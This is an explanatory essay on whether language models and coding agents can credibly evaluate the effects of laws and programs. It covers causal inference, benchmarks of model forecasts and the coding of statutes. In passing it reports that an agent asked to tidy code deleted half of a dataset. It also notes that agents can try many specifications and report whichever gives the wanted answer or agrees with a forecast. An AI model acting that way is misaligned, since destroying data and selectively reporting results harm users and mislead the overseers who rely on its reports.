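# Can language models credibly evaluate the effects of laws and programs?

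## What a credible evaluation of a law or program requires

Policy evaluation is the study of how a law or public program worked and what it changed. Governments do it to learn what is worth keeping and to account for the money they spent. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance for British departments, distinguishes process evaluation (whether officials delivered the program as planned), impact evaluation (what the program changed), and value-for-money evaluation (whether the benefits justified the cost). Impact evaluation requires measuring what changed and then making a case for how much of that change the law or program caused.

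Until recently, economists and statisticians did this work, often over many months. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now do much of it. These are language models that write, run and revise code with little or no human help. An official can give an agent a question about a law and have a report with tables, charts and code the same day. The overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the report, will rarely have the time or skill to redo it. It therefore helps to know which parts of an evaluation its credibility depends on, especially since much of the reasoning behind it does not appear in any computer output.

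### The outcome nobody can observe

Anyone who says a program raised earnings is comparing what its participants earned with the counterfactual, which is what they would have earned without it.

Economists write this with potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome with the program, Y(1), and an outcome without it, Y(0). D = 1 marks the people who took part and D = 0 the people who did not. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic program. The child's test score at the end of the year can be observed, but not the score the child would have earned in the standard program.

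Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the outcome would have stayed the same without the intervention. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. Earnings change even without training, so a simple before-and-after comparison of trainees is weak evidence. The other way is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on each individual, because different people can supply information about Y(1) and about Y(0). How those people came to be in or out of the program then matters a great deal.

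For a program that already exists, a natural target is the average effect on the treated:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

This is the average difference the program made to the people who took part. It equals E[Y(1) | D = 1] minus E[Y(0) | D = 1]. The first term is the participants' average recorded outcome, which anyone with the data can compute. The second is the average outcome they would have had without the program, which no dataset contains.

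Take a fictional job program. Afterwards the trainees earn $18,000 a year on average and the people who did not train earn $21,000. The naive comparison is −$3,000, and a newspaper might report that the training hurt people. But job programs tend to attract people whose prospects are poor. Suppose the trainees would have earned $16,500 without the program. Then the effect on them is +$1,500, and the naive figure breaks up like this:

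18,000 − 21,000 = (18,000 − 16,500) + (16,500 − 21,000)

−3,000 = +1,500 − 4,500

The −$4,500 is selection bias, the gap that would have separated the two groups even without the program. Here it is three times the size of the effect and has the opposite sign. We know the $16,500 figure only because the example is fictional; in a real evaluation, someone has to argue for it.

The notation also assumes, without stating it, that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. The econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that analysts usually make this assumption. If trainees take jobs that other people would have filled, the program also partly determines the $21,000. This is a greater concern for laws that change a whole labor market than for a small training program.

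### Estimand, identification and estimation

A credible evaluation must define its estimand, the exact causal quantity it seeks, by stating which effect, on whom, and over what period. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, argues that every quantitative study should define this target in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. "The effect of the job program" is too vague to measure, but "the average effect on the yearly earnings of people who enrolled in 2024, one year after they finished" would do. A minister who may close the program needs the effect on the people who enroll, while one who may make it compulsory needs the effect on people who have so far stayed away, which could be much smaller.

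Identification is the argument that the available data, under stated assumptions, can reveal the estimand. Dominitz and Manski use the term "identification problem" for difficulties that do not diminish as the sample grows, so one can check for such a problem by asking whether the difficulty would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose the outcome is having a job, and 70% of trainees have one. With no assumptions, the share who would have had a job without the training could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the effect on the trainees is between −30 and +70 percentage points. Even records on a million more trainees would not narrow that range; only an assumption or a different kind of data can. The strongest common assumption is that, without the training, trainees would have had the same outcomes on average as non-trainees. It reduces the range to a single number, which was −$3,000 in the earnings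 example.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate the same thing with a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded, so the data alone show only that Trump's support in the population was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Assuming that the people who didn't respond resembled those who did gives an estimate of 54.4%, but nearly all of its precision comes from that assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

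The two econometricians recommend a middle course. Suppose 80% of non-trainees and 70% of trainees have jobs, and the evaluator can defend the claim that, without training, the trainees' employment rate would have been 5 to 25 points below the non-trainees'. Then between 55% and 75% of trainees would have had jobs without the program, so its effect is between −5 and +15 points. This range is less satisfying than a single number, but it may be all that the evidence supports.

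The last step is estimation, which means computing the effect and its uncertainty once the design is fixed. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. Suppose the estimated effect is $1,500 with a standard error of $600. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from about $300 to $2,700. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 samples.

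Researchers call an estimate statistically significant at the 5% level when a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. In practice, the estimate must be more than about two standard errors from zero. The $1,500 estimate is significant because it is 2.5 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of $1,000 it would not be significant, but that would not show that the program had no effect, since the interval would stretch from −$500 to $3,500.

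None of this arithmetic detects selection bias. In a large dataset, the naive estimate of −$3,000 might have a standard error of $100, putting it thirty standard errors from zero. A sample four times as large would cut the standard error to $50, but the bias would still be −$4,500.

### From elaborate models to research designs

For much of the twentieth century, economists tried to correct for selection with statistical models. They wrote an equation for earnings, added variables that might explain the gap between participants and nonparticipants, and took the program's coefficient as its effect. In the 1970s some also modeled the choice to take part, which required strong assumptions about that choice. Confidence in these methods fell in the 1980s. Edward Leamer argued in 1983 that results were often fragile because they depended on the specification (the sample, variables, controls, model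 and standard errors). In 1986 Robert LaLonde found that standard adjustments could give estimates far from the result of a real experiment.

In the early 1990s, a group of labor economists began looking for situations in which a rule, a border or chance had determined who was subject to a policy. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994), for instance, compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the state line in Pennsylvania, which had not. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke named this shift in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that empirical work had become more believable mainly because researchers were using better research designs. A research design is the source of variation and the comparison meant to isolate the policy's effect.

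*Labour by Design* (2022), a survey of the work for which Card, Angrist and Guido Imbens received the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, describes a change in how researchers plan their studies. Researchers had often chosen the statistical method first. In a convincing study, the research design now determines the method, and the researchers openly state their main concerns about bias when they discuss the design.

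The fictional job program shows why the order matters. Suppose it had 1,000 places and 2,000 applicants, and the office drew lots. The losers' average earnings, about $16,500, would then estimate what the winners would have earned without training. If all the winners train and none of the losers do, subtracting the losers' average from the winners' gives about +$1,500, with no elaborate model. The same subtraction gave −$3,000 before, and only the way people got into the program has changed. *Unconfoundedness*, a chapter in an online textbook on causal inference, explains that a causal reading of the comparison depends on how the treatment was assigned and cannot be justified by a statistical model alone.

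Political science has adopted these standards only in part. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, used language models to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2003 and 2023. Among quantitative studies that tried to explain something, the share with a design-based approach rose from 15% to 40%, while the share that relied on modeling assumptions fell from 57% to 39%. But in 2023, 44% of the design-based studies were survey experiments, which mostly test how people respond to a piece of text. Only 22% of the design-based observational studies reported a placebo test, in which the researcher looks for an effect where none should exist. Pre-analysis plans, which commit researchers to an analysis before they see the results, appeared in 6% of experimental papers. Torreblanca and colleagues measured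 how researchers justify their claims, and say they cannot tell whether the findings are now more often right. Journal practice still differs from the textbook standard, which matters for anyone comparing machines with "the human standard".

Some critics of the movement complain that it narrows research, since researchers may study effects they can identify and neglect more important questions. Nobody assigns democratization or the formation of a state at random, and *Labour by Design* itself concedes that some questions may lie beyond any design. A national law that takes effect everywhere at once poses a similar problem because it leaves no untouched region for comparison.

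Critics also doubt that the results apply to other populations. A study has internal validity when its findings are credible for the people studied, and external validity when they carry over to another population of interest. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who drew this distinction, ranked internal validity first. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects that economists extended this ranking from experiments to observational studies and treated external validity as an afterthought. Dominitz and Manski apply this criticism to the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people whose participation would change with some outside nudge. They argue that it is irrelevant to decisions and that researchers pursue it because they can identify it. Their complaint is fair for most decisions, but it seems too strong as a general rule.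 If the nudge is an invitation letter and the government is deciding whether to send more letters, the people a letter would sway are close to the group it should care about.

The economist Angus Deaton argues that people trust even randomized trials too much. One misunderstanding he lists is the belief that randomization makes the groups equal in everything except the treatment. It does so only on average, over many hypothetical draws. In a single draw the groups can differ by chance, and in a small trial they can differ a lot. In practice, some participants also drop out, and others ignore their assignment.

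These objections limit how a reader may use the +$1,500 figure, which is a finding about certain trainees in one place and period, but they don't make the −$3,000 figure any more credible. A government that wants to know what its own law changed needs this kind of finding, while one that wants to copy the law also needs an argument for why its own people and labor market would respond the same way.

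### The steps, and the agent's part in each

Coding agents now take part in every stage of this work. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, from early 2026, is a first-hand account of how political scientists used them. The agent proposes a plan for the user to approve or change, searches for papers and data, writes and runs scripts in R and Python, fixes its errors and drafts the text. These tasks fit into the steps of an evaluation as follows.

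1. Fix the question and the estimand. The agent turns a loose request into a plan. The plan contains a choice of estimand whether or not anyone notices it.
2. Find out what earlier studies concluded. The agent searches the literature and summarizes it, or the model simply answers from what it absorbed in training.
3. Turn the law and its outcomes into data. Somebody has to record where the law applied, to whom and from what date, and match those records to earnings, deaths or whatever the outcome is. The agent reads the legal texts, downloads files and writes the code that joins them.
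4. Choose the research design. The agent can propose a comparison and write out the assumptions behind it.
5. Deal with confounders, which are things that influence both who gets the policy and the outcome. The agent selects the variables to adjust for, and a poor selection can add bias as well as remove it.
6. Compute the estimate and its standard error. The agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.
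7. Probe the result. Robustness checks re-estimate the effect on the same data with other reasonable choices, and a reproduction obtains the result again from the same data. An agent can do dozens of these in the time a person needs for one. It can also try dozens of specifications and report the one that gives the wanted answer.
8. Write up and publish, with the code, the uncertainty and the limits. The agent drafts the prose and the tables.

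Evaluators need not follow these steps in strict order, and they often return to the first after discovering a missing variable at the third. But they should settle the estimand and the design before anyone sees the results. The UK government now expects transparency by default, including preregistration where proportionate, according to its *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026). A public record of the plan lets outsiders check whether the evaluators changed the question after seeing the results.

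The Brookings writers used Claude Code to produce a twenty-page summary of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistical analyses and replication files, in under an hour, so speed is no longer the obstacle. But they also report that an agent asked to tidy some code and data deleted half of the data, which its owner later recovered. They also worry about "collective p-hacking", in which hundreds of researchers send agents into the same dataset. If a hundred teams each test for an effect that does not exist, about five will find one that is significant at the 5% level, even if they all do the analysis properly, and those five are the most likely to publish.

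### A correct number and a credible claim

An agent asked to compare the trainees' earnings with everyone else's will compute a difference of −$3,000, and a second agent that runs the same code will get the same figure. The claim that training cut earnings by $3,000 is still false, even though the data are real and the code works as intended.

An evaluation can also have a sound design and still produce a wrong number. Suppose the office did draw lots, but the script that cleans the data discards everyone with zero earnings. If the program's main benefit was getting people into work at all, the estimate will miss most of that benefit.

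An overseer needs different checks for the two cases. The overseer can find the cleaning error by reading the code closely and looking at the discarded records, but not by rerunning the code, which would only repeat the mistake. The missing $16,500 in the first case can't be detected from the code or the dataset. The overseer has to ask how people came to be in the program and whether the comparison group could plausibly stand in for them. The answer may come from an eligibility rule or from what the person who ran the office remembers.

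Dominitz and Manski doubt that machines will help much with this. They find that published machine-learning research mostly handles missing data as social scientists long have, by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones. They found no research that used weaker assumptions, which yield a range of answers. They see no sign that current AI will do better than humans at developing credible assumptions, though they allow that some future approach might. Part of their argument holds however capable the models become, because no amount of computing makes a counterfactual observable. The rest applies less well to coding agents. How algorithms fill gaps in datasets is weak evidence about a language model that has read the econometrics textbooks and can write code for bounds as readily as for a regression. An agent would also be useful to an overseer even if it only chose and defended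 assumptions about as well as a competent economist, and researchers can test whether today's agents do.

In new guidance, the UK government warns of opaque AI systems, biased data, and probabilistic outputs that make results hard to replicate. It says human evaluators are essential for designing the methodology, interpreting the findings and assuring their quality.

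## Stating an effect without analysing new data

The easiest way to use a language model on a policy question is to ask it what the policy does. For example, an official might ask "How much did our job program raise earnings?" and within seconds get the answer "about $1,500 a year", without using a dataset or code.

A language model's answer about the effect of a job program could be recall of a published study in its training text, an inference from similar programs described there, or a forecast of what an unreleased study will find. The answer looks the same in all three cases, but an official would check each one differently. The official would look up the study to check recall, ask whether the other programs really were similar to check an inference, and compare a forecast with the result once it comes out.

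### Guessing the direction of an effect

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a large test that mixes recall with inference. The researchers began with 5,006 economics working papers that eight leading economics and finance journals later published. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its causal claims, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two readings. Each claim has a cause, an outcome and one of four results: positive, negative, none (no statistically significant effect) or mixed. It also comes with a description, of up to 100 words, of the time, place and people studied. Three other models then graded every claim against its paper, and the researchers discarded the 27.3% that scored too low, which left 10,490 claims from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors checked a sample of 206 claims and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter.

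The October 2026 revision covers 19 models. The newest are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all of which now have successors. In the simplest task, the model reads the context, the cause and the outcome, and picks one of the four results. On 947 economics questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 73.4% and GPT-5.2 72.9%.

Some of the models' accuracy may come from recalling the published papers. Lee and colleagues took 68 of the questions, which contain no titles or authors, and asked the models to identify the paper behind each. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title, journal and at least one author for 78% of them, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.2. The three models that recognized the most papers, all from Google, were also the three most accurate on the economics questions. However, no model was reliably more accurate on the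 papers it could name. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model may learn a finding without being able to name its source.

In a second task, the model reads a finding from one study and predicts the result of a related study in another setting. For example, it might read that a larger subsidy raised insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then predict what subsidies did on an American insurance exchange. Average accuracy across the 19 models was 74.75%, not much better than the 70.12% they would have scored by copying the first study's result. When the two studies disagreed, average accuracy fell to 44.27%, which was 11.54 points lower than when the models saw no example study. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% in these cases and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. An official who gives a model an encouraging study from abroad and asks what to expect at home may largely get the foreign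 result back.

### Programs that did nothing

The models did worst on null effects. When a study had found no statistically significant effect, they predicted this only 19.16% of the time, averaged over all models and tasks, compared with 77.58% accuracy for positive effects. An earlier version of the paper, with somewhat different models and questions, reported 9.5% for null effects.

The benchmark is a little unfair here because a null result may only reflect a small sample, which a 100-word description rarely reveals. A model that answers "positive" may then be right about the true effect even though its answer doesn't match the paper's result. The average also includes some very small models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than most on the rarer categories. But models also seem to give definite answers when they lack the information to support them. When Lee and colleagues removed the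 context and offered "unknown" as an option, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose it for only 6.8% of the economics questions.

This weakness matters more outside the leading journals, because null results are common there. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) studied hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomized trials, and found that about two-thirds of the results that became public were null. If the average accuracy rates from *EconCausal* carried over to these results, the models would be right only a little more than a third of the time. That is a rough calculation, and newer models may well do better, but a minister deciding whether to close a program needs to know if it had no effect.

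### Forecasting trials before the results are out

Testing a model on results that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, guards against recall because those results should not be in the data. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used this approach to test forecasts of both the size and direction of effects.

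Vivalt searched two public registries of planned studies for projects whose first findings appeared in 2026 and found 39 papers, 37 of them on randomized studies. The other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, using difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them; neither model received the finished papers. Each forecasting model then read the plan without internet access and gave an expected effect and a range. Vivalt matched the questions to reported results and removed poor matches, leaving 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

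Each model was tested only on papers released after its cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is April 30, 2026, was asked 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean absolute error was 0.098. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies, usually from person to person. Dividing by it puts outcomes such as earnings and test scores on the same scale. The table compares the models on those 21 papers by mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

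| Forecaster | Reported cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | none | 0.035 |
| Always predicting zero | none | 0.040 |

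All six models beat both simple rules. Apart from GPT-5.1 they are close together, and 21 papers are too few to rank them.

Vivalt also compared the forecasts with an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programs. Predicting each of those studies from others of the same intervention and outcome gave a median error of 0.093. This can't be compared directly with 0.053, because effects in the older collection were larger. After Vivalt rescaled them to match, the mean squared error was 0.035 for predictions from other studies and 0.021 for Astra. With so few papers, a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The study included no human forecasters working on the same questions, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have done better.

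A training cutoff doesn't fully rule out recall, because findings are often public before the paper is. Vivalt found some in seminar abstracts, slides and press coverage, and excluded any paper with an earlier disclosure. The models recalled results from some of the excluded papers, which suggests that the precaution was needed, but reported recalling none from the 39 papers that were kept. Vivalt also tried removing the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half the sample, and every model's forecasts were still more accurate than the average of the remaining papers.

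The plans also helped Astra in a less obvious way, because some included findings from a pilot. Among these were the plans for two papers, on admissions to nursing homes and on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, which supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Excluding all papers whose plans contained pilot findings raises Astra's mean squared error only to 0.023. This is reassuring, though it leaves 251 questions from 18 papers.

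Other researchers have models play the participants in an experiment and then compare the simulated groups. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4, a 2023 model, for 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, matching or beating human forecasters. The results were much worse for the vaccination trials in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026). GPT-4o and four open-weight models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the simulated effects varied erratically in sign and size. Training the models on a pilot sample corrected the rates, but the errors in the effects were still indistinguishable from those of forecasts made without any model. It is probably easier to predict how people will answer a survey after reading a short text than whether they will get vaccinated.

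### How large is an error of 0.053?

Suppose yearly earnings in the fictional job program have a standard deviation of $15,000. The median error of 0.053 standard deviations is then about $800, roughly half the program's true effect of $1,500, or 0.1 standard deviations. The mean error of 0.098 is nearly $1,500, about as large as the effect. The mean is so far above the median because the errors for a few papers were very large.

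An error this small therefore means little until we compare it with the error of a cruder method. Guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about $1,200 here. The forecast's error is roughly $400 smaller. That improvement is useful, but the forecast often still won't be accurate enough to show whether a program pays for itself.

Some of the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the trials' published estimates, which nobody can predict. On the questions with known standard errors, this noise accounts for about two-fifths of Astra's mean squared error. Removing it leaves a mean squared error of 0.0145, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.12 standard deviations, or about $1,800 for the job program. That is a better guide to how far a forecast may lie from the true effect, at least for trials like these.

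The models estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 contained it 65.3% of the time. Estimates with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so a wide range is a reason to trust the estimate less.

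### Effects that nobody reported

Vivalt could score a forecast only if the paper reported a matching number. Opus 5 and Astra produced 14,103 questions, but only 5,307 had a match. Many of the unmatched questions are probably harmless, since a model can generate far more combinations of outcome, subgroup and date than any paper would print. But some may matter, because researchers don't always publish results for the hypotheses they register. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues coded more than 5,000 registered hypotheses from 318 trials and found public results for only 42% of them eight to nine years later.

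Missing results could make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, a model might forecast an effect of 0.10 for ten outcomes, of which five turn out to be exactly 0.10 and five turn out to be zero. Its average error is 0.05 if the researchers publish all ten results, but zero if they publish only the five that match the forecast. Missing results could also make a model look less accurate than it is, if it correctly forecast no effect for those outcomes. Nobody can tell which way the bias runs without the unreported numbers.

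The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, due to open in December 2026, will at least remove the worry about leaks, because teams will submit forecasts by March 2027 for trials whose results are not yet out. The organizers will score the forecasts as results arrive, but presumably will not score outcomes that researchers never report.

### Reading a surprising estimate against a forecast

A forecast from a model with a good forecasting record is evidence about a program's effect, but it isn't an evaluation, because it includes no observation of what happened after the program began. If two states adopt the same plan and one implements it badly, a model given only the plan will make the same forecast for both, so a government still has to examine what happened to find out what its own program changed.

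Vivalt's models predict what a paper will report, which may differ from the true effect when no one randomized the law. A well-run trial should report something close to the true effect plus noise. But if most published comparisons of trainees with non-trainees suffer from the same selection bias, a model could forecast the next one very accurately by predicting the bias too.

An overseer can still use a forecast as a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the new evidence. The standard way to combine the two weights each by its precision:

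combined = (forecast/F² + estimate/S²) / (1/F² + 1/S²)

Here F is the forecast's typical error and S is the uncertainty of the new estimate. Suppose the forecast for the job program is +$1,500, with F = $1,800, and a lottery-based evaluation then reports +$4,500, with a standard error of S = $600. The combined estimate is +$4,200, so a sound and reasonably precise study gets much more weight than the forecast.

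Now suppose the report contains the naive comparison, −$3,000 with a standard error of $100. The formula then gives −$2,986, so the forecast has made almost no difference. This result is wrong because the $100 leaves out selection bias. If the overseer thinks the design could easily be off by $3,000 and uses that for S, the combined figure is about +$300, give or take $1,500, which correctly reflects how little the overseer knows.

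The $4,500 gap between the estimate and the forecast is two and a half times the forecast's typical error, which is a reason to ask how people got into the program before believing that training cut their earnings. This gap is more useful than an average of the two numbers, so it would be a mistake simply to average every estimate with a forecast. The gap doesn't prove the report wrong, since forecasts sometimes miss badly and even well-calibrated 80% ranges exclude one result in five.

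Comparing a forecast with an estimate is most useful if the overseer obtains the forecast before seeing the estimate, using a description written before the results were known. The agent doing the analysis should not see the forecast, because it could then try specifications until one agrees, and the overseer would mistake the agreement for confirmation.

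## Turning laws and outcomes into data

An evaluation, unlike a forecast, needs a dataset. For a state law, this is usually a table with a row for each state and year, a column for whether the law was in force, and a column for the outcome. Someone has to fill in both columns before running a regression, and reading the statutes is often not enough to determine whether a law should be coded as in force.

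Prescription drug monitoring programs are a good example. These state databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs let a doctor see whether a patient is already getting pills elsewhere. Many states have also required prescribers to check the database. An official might ask whether these laws reduced opioid prescribing.

### When the law began

Tennessee's prescription drug monitoring program has at least three possible start dates. According to *Evaluating State-Level Prescription Drug Monitoring Program (PDMP) and Pill Mill Effects*, the state introduced an electronic program in 2003, an operational one in 2010 and a mandatory one in 2013. The date to use is 2013 for measuring the effect of requiring doctors to check the database, and 2010 for the effect of having a working database at all.

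Even a single requirement has a date of passage, an effective date and a date of first enforcement. Some doctors may change their habits when they hear about the bill, while others may change only after a colleague is fined. The evaluator has to choose the date that fits how the law is supposed to work.

Finding a law's start date takes legal research. *Protocol*, the plan for a study of laws against high-risk opioid prescribing, notes that the codified law sometimes omits the effective date. In those cases, the researchers used session laws (the acts as the legislature passed them), regulations and government websites. For *State-level prescription drug monitoring program mandates and adolescent injection drug use*, researchers compared the dates in two standard databases. Where the databases disagreed, they read the legislation and contacted the officials who ran the programs. Horwitz,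 Davis and colleagues (2021) developed a research protocol for telling the various start dates apart.

A wrong date usually makes the estimated effect too small. Suppose Tennessee's requirement cut prescribing by 10% from the start of 2013, and nothing else set the state apart from its comparison states. An evaluator who compares the four years before the law with the four years after it will estimate −10% with the right date. If the law is misdated to 2010, the estimate is −2.5%, because only one of the four "after" years contains the effect. If it is misdated to 2015, the estimate is −5%, because two of the four "before" years contain the effect.

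A wrong date can also cause the estimate to include the effect of some other event. If the police had closed a string of pill mills in 2010, an evaluator who used the 2010 date would attribute the effect of the closures to the database. And if doctors reacted when the law passed, an evaluator who uses the effective date will see prescribing fall before that date and may wrongly conclude that the state was already on a different trend.

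### Which places had it

Many laws cover only some people or some of the year. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, a study of overdose deaths, counted any law that required any prescriber to check the monitoring database before prescribing a category of drugs likely to contain opioids. It included laws with narrow exemptions, such as for palliative care, and left out laws that applied only to places like pain clinics. The researchers recorded the share of each year that a law was in effect and lagged that share by one year. A law that began on October 1, 2012 would count as 0.25 for deaths in 2013 and as 1 for deaths in 2014. Another team could reasonably include the pain-clinic laws or drop the lag, but it would then estimate a slightly different effect.

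When a law is repealed, its column should go back to zero, but doctors may keep checking out of habit, so the years after repeal don't reliably show what would happen without the law. An evaluator who reads only current statutes may also miss that the law ever existed.

Mistakes about which states had the law tend to shrink the estimate, because some "law" states had none and some comparison states had one. If the effect is the same everywhere and the mistakes are unrelated to prescribing, then

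estimated effect = true effect × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of states coded "law" that actually had the law, and p₀ is the share of states coded "no law" that actually had it. With p₁ = 90% and p₀ = 20%, a true effect of −10% would be estimated as −7%.

### How well models code statutes

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling tables of how state unemployment insurance laws differ. A language model could do this kind of work far faster, and researchers already use automated methods to code far more documents than a team of lawyers could. *Measuring the Policy Content of Legislation*, for example, describes sorting 1.591 million state legislative documents from 2009 to 2023 by policy topic.

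Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the Labor Department's tables into a test called LaborBench. They gave five models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, a search tool over the state codes. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right 68% of the time. In one case, it correctly found that Colorado counts someone as an employer if they employ a worker on 20 days, each in a different week, but it misread the nearly identical federal rule as 20 weeks. An evaluator who relied on that answer would have recorded a difference between the two laws that doesn't exist. These models are all old now, and several were small even then, so 68% is a poor guide to what a current model can do.

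*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested three specialized tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the same benchmark. One is STARA, a research system from Stanford that adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model classifies it. The other two are commercial products.

| Tool, March 2026 | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
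|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the lawyers' tables | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The last row accounts for the lawyers' own mistakes. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions the Labor Department had missed. They didn't check the commercial tools' answers as fully, so the last row isn't comparable with those tools' results.

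Even at 92% accuracy, classification errors would distort an evaluator's estimates. The published counts imply that roughly 9% of STARA's "no" answers were wrong. If a state law had p₁ = 94% and p₀ = 9%, an evaluator would estimate an effect of −10% as about −8.5%.

Many of STARA's remaining errors involved timing. For example, it reported that Michigan uses a benefit formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, because the old rule is still printed in the code. This error was partly due to the benchmark's question, which didn't specify whether expired rules should count. But an evaluator needs the history of a law, and LaborBench tests only whether a state has a provision, not when it began. Its scores may therefore overstate how well a model can fill in dates.

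When a dataset covers only the fifty states, it makes sense for a person to check every entry. Checking a "yes" is quick if the model cites the provision behind it. Checking a "no" is harder because there is no provision to look up, and STARA missed some rules because they appear in regulations rather than statutes. With thousands of city ordinances or a million case notes, nobody can check every entry, so the evaluator needs a way to account for the model's errors.

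### Why high accuracy isn't enough

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) shows that a model that is right 95% of the time can still badly distort an analysis. The amount of distortion depends on whether the model's errors are related to the other variables in the analysis, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Suppose a model reads caseworkers' notes from the fictional job program to determine who has found a job. Half of the trainees and half of the non-trainees have one, so the program had no effect on employment. But the trainers write cheerful notes, and the model wrongly counts 10% of all trainees as employed, while making no mistakes about the non-trainees. If the groups are the same size, the model is 95% accurate, yet its results show employment of 60% among trainees and 50% among non-trainees, so the program appears to raise employment by 10 percentage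 points.

A second model might be wrong about 20% of the people in each group, with as many errors in one direction as in the other. It would find 50% in both groups and correctly report no effect, although its accuracy is only 80%. (It would shrink an effect that was really there.)

When the model measures the outcome, the general result for a regression is simple:

estimate from model's codes = estimate from true codes + λ

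λ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the explanatory variable, here participation in the program. For the first model λ is +10 points and for the second it is zero. When the model codes the explanatory variable instead, such as whether a state had the law, the bias combines the dilution described earlier with any link between the coding errors and the outcome.

Ludwig and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano sort 10,000 congressional bills by policy area, then estimated how the topics related to facts about each bill, such as its sponsor's party. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the wording of the prompt, so an evaluator could pick the version that gave the result they preferred.

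### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

Their remedy is an old idea from the study of measurement error. It takes five steps.

1. Write down the rule a careful person would use to code each text.
2. Draw a random sample of the texts and have people code it by that rule, ideally without seeing the model's answers.
3. Run the model on all the texts, including the sample.
4. In the sample, subtract the human code from the model's code for each text and average the differences. This estimates the model's error.
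5. Subtract that error from the estimate for the full set of texts, and let the standard error reflect both parts.

For a simple share, with N texts in all and n of them hand-coded, the corrected estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ mᵢ − (1/n) Σ (mⱼ − hⱼ)

The first sum is over all the texts, and the second is over only the hand-coded ones. Here m is the model's code and h is the human's code, and each is either 0 or 1.

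Suppose a model reads 100,000 case notes and codes 30% of them as reporting a job. People then code a random sample of 400 by hand. In that sample, the model wrongly coded 24 notes as reporting a job and missed 8 that did, so it overstated the share by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points. The corrected share is 30 − 4 = 26%.

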